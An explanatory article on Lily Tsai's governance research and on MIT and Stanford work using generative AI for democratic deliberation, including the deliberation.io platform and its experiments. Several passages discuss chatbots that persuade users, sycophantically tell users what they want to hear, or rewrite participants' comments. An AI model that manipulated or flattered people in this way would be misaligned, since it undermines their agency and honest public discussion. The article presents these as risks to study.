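# Lily Tsai on generative AI for democratic deliberation and citizen involvement in AI policy

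## Tsai's research on accountability and trust, and the move to AI

Lily L. Tsai is a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who studies why citizens cooperate with governments and how they hold officials to account. Since 2024, Tsai and several co-authors have argued that generative AI can help large numbers of people discuss public questions together, provided it supports citizens' judgment without taking it over. To test the idea, they and colleagues at Stanford built a website, deliberation.io, which the city government of Washington, DC tried out in 2025. Tsai wrote two earlier books alone, but nearly all of the AI work is joint.

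Tsai joined MIT in 2004 and chaired its faculty from 2021 to 2023, according to MIT Concourse's *Lily Tsai*. As chair, Tsai ran the faculty's deliberation over a statement on free expression and academic freedom. MIT Political Science's *Professor Lily Tsai* lists Tsai's current posts as Ford Professor of Political Science and director of Concourse, a teaching program. Tsai also co-leads the Social Intelligence Mission, which began in 2026, according to MIT's *Lily Tsai*.

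Tsai's AI work is based at the MIT Governance Lab (MIT GOV/LAB), which she founded and directs. MIT GOV/LAB's *Lily L. Tsai* gives the founding year as 2014, while the political science department gives 2016. The lab's social scientists, behavioral scientists and design researchers work with governments, civil society groups and funders to find out whether a program changes how citizens behave or how officials respond to them. Most of this research has taken place in Asia and Africa.

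### Why people cooperate with officials

Tsai's first book, *Accountability without Democracy*, examines why neighboring villages in rural China differed starkly in their roads, schools and other services. Tsai (2007) traced much of the difference to "solidary groups", such as temple organizations and family lineages, whose members feel moral obligations to one another. Such a group can improve services only if it is *encompassing*, meaning it includes everyone the local government serves, and *embedding*, meaning officials belong to it. An official in such a group gains standing among the neighbors by getting a road paved and loses it by neglecting the road. This pressure can work even where citizens have little legal power over officials.

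Tsai could check the argument using lineages, which are organized similarly but differ in size. In the chapter *Lineages and Local Governance*, she reasoned that a lineage covering a whole village should improve services, since whatever benefits the group then benefits the village. Lineages that split a village into factions should help less. The evidence came from case studies and a survey of 316 villages. Tsai (2007), in *Solidary Groups, Informal Accountability, and Local Public Goods Provision in Rural China*, reported that villages with encompassing and embedding groups were more likely to have better public services, other things being equal. Some unmeasured difference between the villages could still explain part of the result.

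The book's title overstates the absence of democracy. China's central government introduced elections for village officials in 1988, and Tsai discusses them in the chapter *Accountability and Village Democratic Reforms*. She claims that elections alone do not explain which villages got services. In *Elections in China*, Martinez-Bravo, Padró i Miquel and colleagues (2014) later followed more than two hundred villages over time and used differences in when elections were introduced to estimate their effects. They found that elections significantly raised the public spending that villagers financed, and probably reduced corruption. Solidary groups and elections may both matter. Tsai had conceded that officials with other political resources can ignore informal pressure, and that communities that rely on it may put less effort into building formal institutions.

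The second book, *When People Want Punishment* (2021), moves from officials' behavior to citizens' support for authoritarian leaders. Its central concept is retributive justice, which Tsai defines in MIT News' *Punishment for the people* as "the just allocation of punishment when there is wrongdoing". Distributive justice concerns who gets material goods, and procedural justice concerns the impartial application of law. In *A Retributive Justice Model of Citizen Engagement*, Tsai (2021) argues that people want their rulers to govern on some moral basis. Punishing wrongdoers deters others, but it also publicly upholds the community's values, which makes the leader appear moral. Citizens may respond with support and voluntary compliance, even when the leader restricts their liberties.

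China's anticorruption campaigns are the main case. Tsai's opinion research there found strong public interest in the campaigns even without evidence that they reduce corruption. Tsai adds that the central government gives local officials duties without the money to carry them out, so most of them eventually break some rule. The central government can then punish them and take the credit. Opinion data can show that people approve of punishment, but it is much harder to use such data to establish Tsai's larger claim that retributive justice is the foundation of any stable political system.

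Tsai and the political scientists Benjamin Morse and Robert Blair studied whether a distrusted government can win trust by approaching citizens directly, which neither book tests. They worked in Monrovia, the capital of Liberia, during the Ebola epidemic of 2014–15. In their survey, 38 percent of residents recalled believing in July 2014 that Ebola was a lie the government told to get money. Blair, Morse and Tsai found in *Public health and public trust* that people with low trust in government were much less likely to take precautions at home.

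The government first sent Ministry of Health staff door to door, and they met disbelief and violence. It then recruited volunteers to canvass their own communities, trained them for a day or two, and gave them T-shirts or badges. *Building Credibility and Cooperation in Low-Trust Settings* (Tsai, Morse and Blair 2020) evaluates this second campaign. In December 2014, interviewers visited 78 randomly selected communities, picked twenty households in each, and questioned one adult per household. *Patterns of Trust and Compliance in the Fight Against Ebola* (Tsai, Blair and Morse 2015) reports a response rate of 95 percent and a sample of over 1,500 people. The main comparisons use just under 1,200 of them. About 40 percent said government health workers had visited them.

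The researchers compared people who reported a visit with people in the same community who did not, adjusting for age, education, income, gender, past voting and other factors.

| Outcome | Difference among those who reported a visit | Sample average |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts the Ministry of Health | +9 points | 27% |
| Supports contested control policies (index from 0 to 1) | +0.15 | 0.56 |
| Went to a public gathering despite the ban | −10 points | 23% |
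| Uses hand sanitizer daily | +10 points | 44% |
| Would obey the government even when disagreeing | +9 points | 45% |
| Broke the curfew | −1 point (not significant) | 11% |
| Thinks the ministry capable of good health care | +1 point (not significant) | 35% |

The largest gap for any single policy, 26 points, was for burial by government workers, which conflicted with local custom. People who reported a visit rated the ministry's honesty higher, but not its competence.

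The visits were not randomly assigned, and the only record of them is what respondents remembered. Canvassers may have sought out friendly households, or friendly people may have been more likely to recall a visit. When Tsai and colleagues checked for this, canvassers said they had tried to reach every household and had simply missed some. People who reported visits were similar to those who didn't on most measured traits, though fewer of them were women. In March 2015 the team re-interviewed 610 people and found that those who had been more trusting in December were no more likely to get a visit over the winter. Trust in the ministry rose by about 10 points more among people who had a winter visit than among the rest, but this estimate is statistically significant only by the loosest of the usual standards. The researchers accept that they cannot rule out hidden differences between the groups.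 The study was careful, but a randomized trial would have provided stronger evidence.

The researchers drew on more than 80 interviews to explain why the volunteers succeeded where ministry staff had failed. They attribute the success to what they call source accountability, meaning that residents could hold the canvassers accountable. Canvassers gave out their phone numbers, and one wrote his on walls around the community. Others showed residents where they lived. Neighbors could see whether a volunteer was getting rich from aid money, and knew where to find anyone who had lied to them. Familiarity is a less likely explanation, because only 30 percent of those who reported a visit had known the canvassers beforehand, and residents at first insulted some volunteers and threw stones at them. In MIT News' *How door-to-door canvassing slowed an epidemic*, Tsai compared the volunteers to guarantors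 of a loan because they vouched for a government that residents did not trust.

The explanation is plausible but less firmly supported than the numbers. The interviews were with people involved in the campaign, and the sample leaned towards communities with the most canvassing, so the account comes largely from those who did the persuading. Other results suggest that contact alone does little. In 2021 Tsai and co-authors reported that community policing programs in six countries, including Liberia, had not built trust in the police. In a 2026 survey experiment in Kenya, Tsai and colleagues told people about a new online government service and found no sign that trust in a private company carried over to the government when the company helped deliver the service.

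None of these studies concerns AI, and their connection to the AI work is an inference. People in rural China and in Monrovia cooperated with authority when they could see that it had obligations to them and they could do something if it failed. If that holds more widely, people have little reason to trust a website that merely collects opinions for officials, however good its software. A 2015 project at the lab is closer to the later work because it studied how officials regard citizens' input when it arrives online rather than through traditional channels such as town halls.

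### Deliberation and the problem of numbers

In Monrovia the government had already decided what it wanted people to do. Deliberation belongs to an earlier stage. It is discussion in which people exchange reasons and reconsider their views before a collective decision. A poll only counts opinions as it finds them. Suppose 60 percent of a city's residents tell a pollster that they oppose a new bus lane. The figure does not reveal whether shopkeepers object to losing delivery space, or whether they would accept a lane that closed to trucks only at rush hour. If shopkeepers and bus riders talk, that compromise may come up, and some of the 60 percent may change their minds. (They may also dig in, which is one reason to study deliberation by experiment.)

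Besides polls and deliberation in this sense, governments have long used town halls and comment periods to hear from the public. At a town hall, officials hold an open meeting and residents speak in turn. The people who come tend to have free evenings and strong feelings, and most only listen. In a comment period, an agency publishes a proposed rule and accepts written responses for some weeks. Anyone can write in, but people address the agency and rarely each other.

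A mini-public comes much closer to the ideal. Organizers choose a small group of citizens, usually by lot so that it mirrors the population, and give them time, expert briefings and trained facilitators. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly of 2016–18, which recommended changing the country's abortion law, had 99 such members and a chair. The format is difficult to enlarge because each added member needs time to speak. If 100 people each speak for three minutes, one round takes five hours; with 10,000 people, it takes 500. Splitting the crowd into small tables shortens the rounds, but every table needs a facilitator, and somebody has to combine what people said at each one. The millions of citizens who don't take part also haven't heard the arguments that changed the members' minds.

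Deliberative platforms are websites for discussing a public question, designed to get around these limits. Taiwanese civic organizers used Polis, the best-known of the early platforms, in a 2015 debate over how to regulate Uber. Participants read other people's short comments one at a time and vote to agree, disagree or pass. They can also submit comments for others to vote on, but they can't reply to anyone's comment.

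The software treats the votes as a grid, with a row for each person and a column for each comment. It compresses the grid into a two-dimensional map that places people who voted alike close together, then sorts them into a few groups. To find common ground, it scores each comment roughly by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement. With two groups, a comment that 60 percent of each group agree with scores 0.36, while one that 90 percent of one group and 10 percent of the other agree with scores 0.09. A large group therefore cannot make a comment score highly if the other group rejects it.

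Leaving out replies removes the place where online arguments usually turn nasty, and it lets thousands of people take part without a moderator for each conversation. But it also removes much of what distinguishes deliberation from a poll, because participants can vote against a comment without giving a reason and its writer never has to answer an objection. Language models made it conceivable to restore some of that exchange, by questioning participants about their reasons or summarizing what thousands of them had written.

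### The AI work, 2024 to 2026

Tsai's first papers on the subject appeared in 2024. In March, she and the computer scientist Alex Pentland, with four co-authors, published a framework for using generative AI on deliberative platforms. Tsai and Pentland followed it with a chapter in a Stanford collection in September and an article in the journal *PNAS Nexus* in October.

Social and Ethical Responsibilities of Computing (SERC), an initiative of MIT's computing college, provided funding for experiments in July 2024. *Inaugural SERC seed grants aim to advance ethical and responsible computing practices* (Park, 2024) lists a project on generative AI and digital democracy, led by Tsai and Pentland, among the sixteen that SERC chose from nearly 70 proposals for grants of up to $100,000. In August the lab joined Stanford's Digital Economy Lab to create the platform, according to *HAI's Digital Economy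 Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* (The Stanford Daily, 2025). The Washington pilot followed in July 2025.

The lab also teaches the subject through a reading group. In *Generative AI & Democracy, SERC Reading Group*, Nuole Chen (2025), the lab's research director, sets out a syllabus that covers both the promise and the dangers. Chen cites a chatbot that explained a finance bill to Kenyans during the 2024 protests, and a fake recording of President Biden that discouraged people in New Hampshire from voting. Twelve students from four universities took part in that year's group. MIT GOV/LAB (2025) reported that one team used deliberation.io to run an experiment about workplace diversity programs. Questions from a chatbot about participants' own reasoning lowered their support for comments opposing such programs, but did not significantly change participants' overall ideological positions.

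Virgile Rennard, a postdoctoral researcher who joined the lab in September 2025, now leads the reading group and teaches a class called Applications of AI for Democracy, according to MIT GOV/LAB. The group showed four posters at MIT on April 30, 2026 (MIT GOV/LAB, 2026). Two of them tested whether language models can stand in for citizens or voters. Anji Zhang had three models vote on eight bills from the US Congress. On most bills, once the models knew the parties' positions, giving them the text of the debate barely changed their votes. Models told to answer as senators tracked the Senate's actual votes, while those told to answer as citizens came closer to public opinion. Mohamed Abdelmeguid asked models to predict how local precincts would vote, and found that the predicted vote shares shifted substantially when he changed the name of the state but none of the facts about the residents.

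## The 2024 framework for generative AI in public discussion

In *Toward building deliberative digital media* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2024), Pentland and Tsai argue that online political discussion goes wrong largely because of how companies designed it, so better design could improve it. They blame the speed of sharing, people's mistaken beliefs about their opponents, and incentives that reward the wrong behavior.

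Pentland and Tsai concede that it is unclear whether misinformation is a worse problem than in earlier generations, but falsehoods now travel faster. During the COVID pandemic, for instance, a false claim could reach people while they were still weighing what health officials had told them. Pentland and Tsai would remove instant reposting and make users pause before sharing, perhaps by asking whether the content is accurate. They write that such prompts can "dramatically reduce" the spread of misinformation, which seems too strong. The review they cite, by Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, found that the prompts lowered people's intention to share false headlines by about 10 percent.

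A few accounts also get most of the attention. Popular accounts attract new followers faster than obscure ones, and in earlier work Pentland and two colleagues showed mathematically that a handful of accounts will come to dominate any network where this happens. Pentland and Tsai propose a tax on accounts that rises with the number of followers, perhaps exempting the first 10,000. They answer the objection that this would tax speech by arguing that influencers are businesses, and that broadcasters and phone companies already pay to use public resources. That argument might not persuade an American court, since in 1936 the US Supreme Court struck down a Louisiana tax that fell only on publications selling more than 20,000 copies a week.

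People from poor and minority communities often stay out of these discussions. Pentland and Tsai think this may be reasonable, since taking part takes time, incurs data fees, and rarely changes anything. They suggest entering participants in a lottery. In one study they cite, a cash lottery raised voter turnout, apparently most among people of lower socioeconomic status, though they say the idea needs more research. They then suggest giving more tickets to people whose chosen policy turns out to be popular, which would turn the discussion into a prediction market. This looks like a mistake, because people who want to win would have a reason to back the policy they expect others to like, even if they think it is a bad one, and those who stuck to unpopular views would get fewer tickets.

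Their example of better design is Polis, the comment-voting platform used in Taiwan's debate over Uber. They credit its success to a few constraints. Each person can post only a few comments a day, and the platform verifies participants' identities, so campaigns and influencers can't flood the discussion. People must vote on other comments before adding their own, which exposes them to other views. Because there is no reply button, a writer who wants attention has to win votes, and the map of opinion encourages people to look for votes on both sides. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, described this as showing people "the face of the crowd".

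These explanations are reasonable, but Pentland and Tsai did not test them on Polis. Much of their evidence for opinion maps comes from experiments on financial decisions, where some answers turn out to be right. A map that helps people predict a share price may not help them decide whether a city should have a bus lane.

### The subversion dilemma

Some of the most damaging mistaken beliefs are about whether opponents will play fair. In *Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding*, Braley, Lenz and Adjodah (2023) studied how such beliefs lead people who value democracy to abandon its norms. Pentland, who also worked on the study, calls the problem the "subversion dilemma", after the security dilemma in international relations. In the security dilemma, one country arms because it fears an attack, its neighbor arms in response, and they may end up in a war that neither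 wanted. Similarly, if supporters of one party expect the other to ignore an election it loses, they may back a candidate who promises to bend the rules first, which gives the other party a good reason to fear them.

In an observational study of 1,973 people, US partisans were more willing to subvert democratic norms the more they believed the other side would. The causation could run the other way, since people who would cheat may assume that everyone would. Braley and colleagues also ran two experiments, with 2,543 and 1,848 participants, in which they told partisans that their opponents were more committed to democratic norms than the partisans had thought. The partisans then became more committed to those norms and less willing to vote for candidates who break them.

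The experiments are good evidence that the beliefs cause some of the behavior, though they measured what people said they would do, not how they voted in real elections. Pentland and Tsai also cite a test of 25 interventions on 32,059 people, in which correcting false beliefs about opponents' intentions reduced support for undemocratic practices. However, this approach works only if opponents really are more committed to democracy than people fear. If a party is planning to ignore the result, accurate information should alarm its opponents.

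Pentland and Tsai also cite Tsai's Liberia study here, as evidence that costly signals of good intentions build trust. The citation directly links Tsai's earlier research to the AI work, but the comparison has a weakness. Volunteers in Monrovia spent weeks going door to door and risked their reputations. A chart of what opponents believe requires no effort or risk from those opponents, so people may find it less convincing.

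### The four principles

The framework dates from March 2024 and appears in *Generative AI for Pro-Democracy Platforms*, by Tsai, Pentland and colleagues including Braley, Nuole Chen, José Ramón Enríquez and Anka Reuel. It is meant to help policymakers, technologists and the public judge whether a use of generative AI would strengthen or weaken democratic discussion. Tsai and her colleagues ask that platforms be transparent and accountable, like any technology that affects the public, and then set out four principles specific to deliberation. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) later explained nearly identical principles in more detail in *Position*, a paper Tsai did not co-author.

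*Preserve agency and autonomy.* People should be able to work out what they want and choose it without manipulation. An AI that explains a zoning proposal in plain language supports this, because the reader still decides. In an April 2024 talk on the framework, published in *Creating New Models for a Better World with AI* (Pentland and Tsai, 2024), Tsai warned against chatbots that nudge people towards agreement by sounding friendly or authoritative.

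AI that drafts statements of common ground is harder to judge. Researchers at DeepMind trained a model to write statements that a group with diverse opinions would likely accept, and participants preferred them to human-written ones more than 65 percent of the time. Pentland and Tsai see promise in this but worry that simply presenting such a statement may be "leading the witness". Tsai added in the talk that quick agreement can leave less room for new ideas. According to *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, the Recursive Public project, led by Chatham House and the Taiwanese group vTaiwan, started from a similar concern about overemphasizing consensus.

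Tsai also wants people to control how closely they engage. In the talk, she compares a good platform to a street with balconies, where residents can watch a public event before deciding whether to go down and join it. Summaries and maps of an online discussion could similarly let people follow an argument without taking part.

*Encourage mutual respect.* Citizens should treat each other as political equals, even when they disagree. AI can remind people of a forum's rules or suggest calmer phrasing. Pentland and Tsai consider this perhaps the most promising use of the technology, because human moderators are expensive. But software that removes harsh comments may also remove the disagreement they express. Tsai warned about moderation that censors too much or silences some viewpoints more than others.

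*Promote fairness, equality and inclusion.* Everyone should have a fair chance to contribute and be heard. Translation can bring in residents whom an English-only consultation would exclude. The risks are biased models and outsiders who manipulate the discussion, for example by running fake accounts. Tsai proposes countering fake accounts by checking that each participant is a real person with a right to take part, while letting them stay anonymous. However, the check may be a barrier for people without documents or with good reasons to fear the authorities.

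*Augment active citizenship.* Pentland and Tsai want AI to help citizens take part, but they rule out AI that performs citizens' duties for them or represents them in policymaking. Under this principle, a tool could help a nurse explain an objection to a clinic's closure, but it could not predict the nurse's opinion and submit it. Tsai also worries that people who depend on AI will stop engaging critically with the issues and with each other's views. The public may agree with the principle. In an international survey by the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, people preferred AI that explains, translates and summarizes to AI that decides for them or represents them. But people who say they want to decide for themselves may still let AI decide when they are busy.

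### One angry comment

The principles can conflict in a single case, even though each is easy to accept on its own. Suppose a city is discussing a new bus lane, and a shopkeeper writes, "This bus lane is a scam by people who have never worked a day in their lives, and it will kill my shop." Before the comment is posted, an AI suggests rewording it as, "I worry that the bus lane will take away the delivery space my shop needs."

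The new version is better for mutual respect. A bus rider can answer a worry about delivery space, perhaps by proposing fixed delivery hours, while the original invites another insult. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) describes a 2023 test of this kind of help by Lisa Argyle and colleagues. American voters with opposing views on gun control talked with each other while an AI suggested less adversarial phrasings. Pentland and Tsai report that this approach encouraged civility without influencing people's opinions.

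The new version is worse for agency because the AI changed what the shopkeeper said. It dropped the accusation of bad faith and guessed why the shop would suffer, when the shopkeeper may have been thinking about months of roadworks. If the AI only suggests the change, the shopkeeper can correct or ignore it. The shopkeeper has little free choice if the platform refuses to post the comment without the change, and none if the platform replaces the text silently.

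Using AI to reword comments could make public discussion more equal or less equal. A resident who writes in a second language may get a fair hearing for the first time. But the tool also has to identify which comments need softening, and software has a poor record at this. Maarten Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that hate-speech classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in African American English. A rewording tool with the same bias would flag some residents' comments as rude more often than their neighbors' comments.

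The effect on active citizenship depends largely on what the shopkeeper would have done without help. Someone who would have given up can now contribute, but someone who would have calmed down and rewritten the comment loses a chance to think it through.

Respect is therefore a reason to use the softer comment, but agency is a reason to keep the original, since "this is a scam" is a political claim as well as an insult, and officials may need to hear it. Pentland and Tsai do not say in their article which principle should take priority, nor does Tsai in her talk. Another proposal in the article would make the conflict worse by telling people how many more participants might agree with them if they amended their statement in one or two places. The shopkeeper would then see how much support each blunt phrase might lose. It would be safer for the AI to ask what exactly would hurt the shop, and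 let the shopkeeper write the answer, than to rewrite the comment.

### The risk of persuasion

Tsai's warning about persuasive chatbots is realistic, because experiments have shown that conversations with a chatbot can shift people's political views. Whoever runs the platform writes a chatbot facilitator's instructions and would presumably not ask it to persuade anyone, but participants usually can't see those instructions.

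A chatbot can also affect opinions without any such instruction. Enríquez and colleagues warn that language models tend to be sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear, and that this amplifies extreme views. A resident who already thinks a bus lane is a scam might become more certain of it.

A large shift in opinion does not prove that an AI has violated anyone's agency, because deliberation is supposed to change some minds. It also matters whether the AI's arguments were accurate and whether people heard the other side. Outsiders would need access to the system to check this. In their 2024 chapter in the Stanford collection, *Rediscovering the Pleasures of Pluralism*, Tsai and Pentland write that online spaces for democratic decisions need rigorous testing, and that governments should regulate them or public bodies should run them.

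### The limits of the principles

The philosophers Seth Lazar and Lorenzo Manuali draw a sharper boundary, keeping language models out of formal democratic decisions. They think the models can still strengthen informal public debate, in which people look for information, organize and hold leaders to account. They argue for the boundary partly because they see parts of the democratic process as valuable in themselves. Listening to other citizens is a plausible example, since something is lost if a model reads everyone's arguments for them, even if its summary is perfect. They also argue that people with unequal power and deep moral disagreements need fair and transparent procedures for settling their differences, and that language models could displace those procedures.

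Enríquez and colleagues adopt this distinction and say they apply it by focusing on AI that supports deliberation. A city consultation is harder to classify. The residents' discussion is informal, but if an AI condenses 5,000 comments into two pages and the council reads only those pages, the AI has influenced a formal decision. Enríquez and colleagues say that none of the uses they propose requires AI to make judgments for participants, but any summary requires judging what to leave out. They acknowledge that summaries by language models often underrepresent minority viewpoints.

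Their position paper, published at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, argues that the four principles are both necessary and sufficient for pro-democratic AI. This is a stronger claim than the framework made. *Generative AI for Pro-Democracy Platforms* presented the principles as requirements "at a minimum", alongside transparency and accountability. The stronger claim belongs to Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, not to Tsai.

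They defend the four principles by considering alternatives. A manipulative system could be fully transparent. Accountability can enforce values but does not specify them, and safety prevents damage without making democracy stronger. Efficiency can do harm, because people need time to reconsider their views. User satisfaction is a poor guide, since users may prefer validation to challenge. These are good reasons to think that none of the alternatives could replace the four principles, but they do not show that the four are enough. For example, transparency may not prevent manipulation, but citizens would struggle to detect manipulation without it.

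The framework also omits accountability, which is a more serious problem given Tsai's own research. Residents of Monrovia seem to have trusted canvassers partly because they could find and confront them. A platform could follow all four principles and still leave residents with nobody to confront if the city ignored what they said.

The principles have also changed. In Pentland and Tsai's article, treating citizens as political equals falls under mutual respect, and the third principle covers both protection from biased algorithms and bad actors and the trust people need to take part. In the 2026 paper, the third principle is about equal opportunity to contribute, and its definition no longer mentions trust. Such changes do little harm in a guide for designers, but they are awkward for a list that is supposed to be complete.

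It is also doubtful that all four are necessary. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticizes research on AI and democracy for concentrating on deliberation and on panels of citizens chosen by lot. It recommends studying lasting publics and how they shape collective behavior. Unions and tenants' associations, for example, persist from one dispute to the next. An AI tool that helped tenants organize against a landlord might help democracy a lot without increasing mutual respect. If "pro-democratic AI" includes such tools, respect is not a necessary feature. If the term covers only AI for deliberation, the claim that all four are necessary is more plausible but applies to much less of democracy.

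## How deliberation.io works and what its experiments found

Deliberation.io lets a city, an organization or a researcher build a public discussion from ready-made modules. *DELIBERATION.IO* (Pei, Enríquez and colleagues, 2025), which Tsai co-wrote, describes the system and summarizes three experiments on it. The platform's home page, *Reimagining Democratic Engagement*, lists her as a co-author of working papers on all four experiments below. MIT GOV/LAB calls the results preliminary. The team's summaries give the direction of each result but no numerical effect sizes, and they include sample sizes only for the Socratic dialogue experiments.

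### A participant's path through the site

Suppose a city asks residents about a new bus lane, and a shopkeeper follows the public link. The site assigns the shopkeeper a token, a code that links one person's answers without using their name. The first module explains the proposal in plain text. In the next, the shopkeeper rates the proposal on a scale from strong opposition to strong support.

Next, in the Socratic dialogue, a language model generates questions about the reasons for the shopkeeper's opinion, such as "How do your deliveries arrive now?" It is not supposed to supply facts or opinions. The Face of the Crowd module then shows how everyone's ratings are distributed. Finally, the shopkeeper writes a comment and votes on other people's comments. As on Polis, nobody can reply directly to a comment.

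Pei and colleagues include a short sample configuration file, which specifies what the site displays. The sample sets up two pages. On the first, people rate a policy on a five-point scale. On the second, they see the distribution of ratings and are asked to explain their position in a box below it.

Suppose 200 residents rate the bus lane. Thirty strongly oppose it, 50 oppose it, 40 are neutral, 60 support it and 20 strongly support it. The average is 2.95 out of 5, which makes the city look indifferent. The display would show 80 people on each side, so a shopkeeper who thought everyone hated the lane would learn that many people support it. But the display updates as answers arrive. If the first 20 people came from a merchants' association and 16 of them were strongly opposed, the next visitor would see 80 percent strong opposition. The module shows the opinions of the people who have responded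 so far, which may differ a lot from the city's.

The order of the modules matters too. In the sample, people write their reasons with the display in view, so the crowd can influence those reasons but not people's first rating. An organizer who wanted independent reasons would move the text box to the first page.

The administrator picks and orders the modules, writes the questions and can change the AI's prompts. They also open, pause and close the discussion, watch the responses come in, and can export them for analysis.

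The team releases the platform's code under the MIT License, which lets anyone inspect, change and reuse it. Outsiders can use the code to check how the site counts votes, but they can't see from it what instructions a particular city gave the AI, because cities can write their own prompts. Cities could solve this by publishing their configuration and prompts with the results.

Two parts of the 2024 framework, translation and identity verification, were less developed in the 2025 system. Translation was still future work. Enríquez and colleagues write that deliberation.io verifies identities while permitting pseudonyms, but the system paper describes public links and anonymous tokens, with no check that a participant is a real resident.

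### Socratic dialogue

The first experiment was about whether people with mental illnesses should be allowed to buy guns. Braley et al. (2025), in *Evaluating the impact of AI-powered reasoning in deliberative processes*, registered a plan to assign 1,500 people at random to five conditions:

- a Socratic dialogue with a language model
- writing a paragraph in support of their own view, without AI
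- a conversation with a language model about their feelings on the issue
- help from a language model with grammar and phrasing only
- a two-minute wait

The comparisons are well chosen. If the dialogue worked only because people like talking to an AI, the grammar helper should work too, and if people just needed to stop and think, the paragraph should be enough. The researchers also varied whether participants could earn a bonus for a thoughtful argument. They measured positions on a slider from −5 to +5, and human and AI raters scored the thoughtfulness of each person's argument from 0 to 6.

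Enríquez (2025) reports in *Beyond argumentation* that the Socratic dialogue moderated extreme positions compared with the paragraph, the emotional conversation and the grammar help. A second experiment, planned for 4,000 people, compared the dialogue with grammar help on abortion, handgun regulation and voter ID. People with extreme views again became more moderate. They also donated more across party lines and endorsed fewer extreme comments. The effects were largest on abortion, where Democrats and Republicans had agreed most at the start. A month later the changes had partly faded, and they had barely spread to other issues.

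The two experiments had about 5,000 participants in total. In its plan, the team expected 1,500 people to be enough to detect a difference of 6 to 10 percentage points in the share who changed position.

Enríquez describes the experiments as preregistered, meaning that the researchers committed to their measures in advance. But the registry lists February 6, 2025 as the start of the intervention and February 26 as the day the team submitted the plan. If those dates are right, the team may have collected much of the first experiment's data before registering.

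The measure of thoughtfulness also seems to have changed. The plan defined it as clarity, coherence and depth, and listed diversity of perspectives as a separate, secondary outcome, but the system paper includes diversity in the thoughtfulness score. Enríquez's analysis of the conversations found that people moderated their views by considering other perspectives more, and that their arguments did not get better. The higher thoughtfulness scores in the system paper may therefore come largely from including diversity.

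Of the four tools, the Socratic dialogue best fits the principle of augmentation, because participants supply every argument themselves. They also reported as much agency as participants in the other conditions. However, the effects were concentrated among people who had low confidence in their opinions and were susceptible to cues from political leaders. Some of them may have taken the AI's questions as a hint that they were wrong. People can feel free even when they are being led, so it would help if independent readers checked the transcripts for leading questions.

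### Seeing the crowd and ordering the comments

The Face of the Crowd experiment was about whether the military should be used against peaceful protesters. Researchers randomly assigned some participants to see how others had answered. According to Pei and colleagues, seeing those answers significantly increased agreement, across party lines, that peaceful protest should be protected. It also made people more willing to sign a petition or contact their representatives.

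This result is plausible because people who learn that others share their view may expect action to achieve more. It also fits augmentation, because the module shows what people think without recommending anything. But a chart can pressure people as well as inform them. Someone who moves towards the majority may have corrected a mistaken belief about opponents, or may dislike being in the minority. To separate these explanations, the researchers could run the experiment on an issue where most participants hold a demonstrably false view. If people moved towards the majority there too, conformity would be the more likely explanation.

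The third experiment, a pilot, varied the order in which people read comments. The researchers first asked participants for their preferences. Some then read comments in random order, some started with comments close to their own view and ended with distant ones, and the rest read them in the reverse order. Compared with random order, starting with similar comments made people feel better represented and more respected, and they considered the process more legitimate.

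These results describe how people felt about the process, and the summary doesn't report whether anyone understood the other side better. There is also a risk outside an experiment, where people can leave whenever they like. A shopkeeper who reads five comments and closes the page would see only other people who dislike the bus lane, and might think the discussion was more legitimate than it was.

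### Moderation and better reasoning

Movement towards the middle of a scale counts as a success in the Socratic experiments, but firm agreement on one side counts as a success in the Face of the Crowd experiment. Few people would want participants to take a more moderate view of using soldiers against peaceful protesters. Whether moderation is an improvement depends on the issue and on why people changed their views.

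Other experiments found that chatbots can also moderate people's views through persuasion. Hruschka and Appel (2026), in *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence*, had chatbots argue against the political views of 1,035 people, which reduced polarization. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, got a similar result in two randomized trials on representative US samples. A persuasive chatbot can therefore shift participants' slider ratings in the same way as a Socratic one, though only the Socratic one is meant to leave the reasoning to them.

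Giving reasons doesn't always moderate people either. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization*, a study of 469 people, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) found that arguing for one's own side with an AI reduced polarization more than arguing for the other side, which supports the Socratic approach. But in another large randomized experiment, people who explained their opinions to an AI interviewer gave more specific reasons and then became more polarized on later questions. The wording of the AI's questions may explain the difference.

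More moderate opinions are therefore weak evidence of better reasoning. Enríquez's finding that people considered more perspectives is better evidence, because it concerns how they thought rather than what they concluded. The evidence would be stronger still if participants could also state an opponent's best argument fairly, or had learned relevant facts. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland mention knowledge gain among existing measures of deliberative quality, and the platform could use it.

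### AI facilitation

The fourth experiment gives AI a larger role. *Beyond Moderation* (Braley, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tests what the team calls Dynamic Deliberation. After a round of comments, a language model drafts a statement of common ground for participants to vote on. The model then proposes a narrower question for the next round, meant to build on any emerging agreement.

This discussion was also about using military force against peaceful protesters. Participants rated the issue from 0 to 100, wrote comments of up to 280 characters, voted on each other's comments and rated the issue again. The comparison group continued with the original question. The researchers' measures of nuance included the number of topics people raised and the variety of words they used. They also asked participants which petition they preferred and whether the process seemed legitimate. They report that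 facilitation produced more nuanced conversations and outcomes that participants liked better, especially among those who started with the most extreme views.

The facilitated group received both a drafted statement and a new question, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Almost any new question might lead people to raise more topics. A third group given a new question written in advance would show whether the AI contributed anything beyond a change of subject.

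Independent research offers some support for using AI to broaden a discussion. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports two preregistered experiments in which a bot watched a chatroom and introduced arguments that nobody had made. The range of arguments grew significantly, whether or not people knew the bot was an AI.

The drafted statement is harder to reconcile with augmentation. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, who worked on *Beyond Moderation*, later distinguished AI that discovers consensus from AI that generates it. Suppose a resident writes, "Let trucks use the bus lane before 9 a.m.," and both shopkeepers and bus riders vote for it. An AI that finds this comment has discovered consensus. If the AI writes the proposal instead, it has generated a consensus statement. They think this risks replacing human deliberation.

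By that test, Dynamic Deliberation generates consensus. Participants' power to vote down the draft is a safeguard, but a vote on a single draft gives them little control over its wording, and they may accept a decent compromise without looking for a better one. Enríquez and colleagues recommend offering several options to avoid this anchoring. The platform could put two or three AI drafts to the vote alongside the residents' most popular comments.

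### Comparison with the Habermas Machine

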